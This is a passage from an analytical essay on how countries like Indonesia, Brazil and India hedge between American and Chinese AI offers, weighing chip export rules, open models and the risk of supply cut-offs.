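or when p is above about 14 per cent. A country that trusts Washington more than that would waste money by preparing. But the backup may also make a cut-off less likely, because a threat to do 30 worth of damage is less persuasive than a threat to do 100.

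The customer loses this protection if the American supplier makes it give up the backup. The UAE removed its Huawei equipment, and Chinese companies can't be local partners in an American package. An open Chinese model is much easier to combine with American chips, because it needs no Chinese engineers or equipment. So the two offers force countries to choose between suppliers of hardware and maintenance more than between models.

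Indonesia has so far not chosen between the American and Chinese offers. It became a founding member of WAICO in July, and GPPi still lists it among the markets the American programme will probably pursue. In November, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security included Indonesia in the new licence requirement for advanced chips, though nothing suggests that joining WAICO caused this. American companies are largely exempt, so Indonesia's easiest way to get access to American chips may now be to let an American company own them.

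Brazil is also a founding member of WAICO and on the new licence list. Washington is trying to persuade both countries to choose American AI while making it harder for their companies to buy the chips. An official in Jakarta or Brasília could reasonably see this as a reason to sign with Beijing as well, even if China can offer only models and training for now.

Frequent changes in American policy make a second supplier more useful. The Biden administration introduced a worldwide system of chip controls, which officials never enforced and the November rule formally abolished. In between, Washington drafted and withdrew the rule that worried the Fudan scholars, and exempted the UAE from licensing. A government planning a data centre that will take three years to build can't be sure which rules will apply when it is ready to buy the chips.

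India's experience with French reactor fuel and Russian satellite navigation suggests that a second foreign supplier can help for a while but may later withdraw or hold back the most useful part. India could combine several foreign AI systems with one of its own, as it has done in navigation, but the failures of NavIC, its own navigation system, show that a domestic system may not be ready when needed.

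Smaller countries can't afford a complete AI system of their own, but they can reduce the harm from losing either supplier. A health ministry could buy American chips outright, run a tested open model on them and train local staff to maintain both. If the United States or China stopped cooperating, its hospitals could keep using the model until the chips wore out, probably in four to six years.
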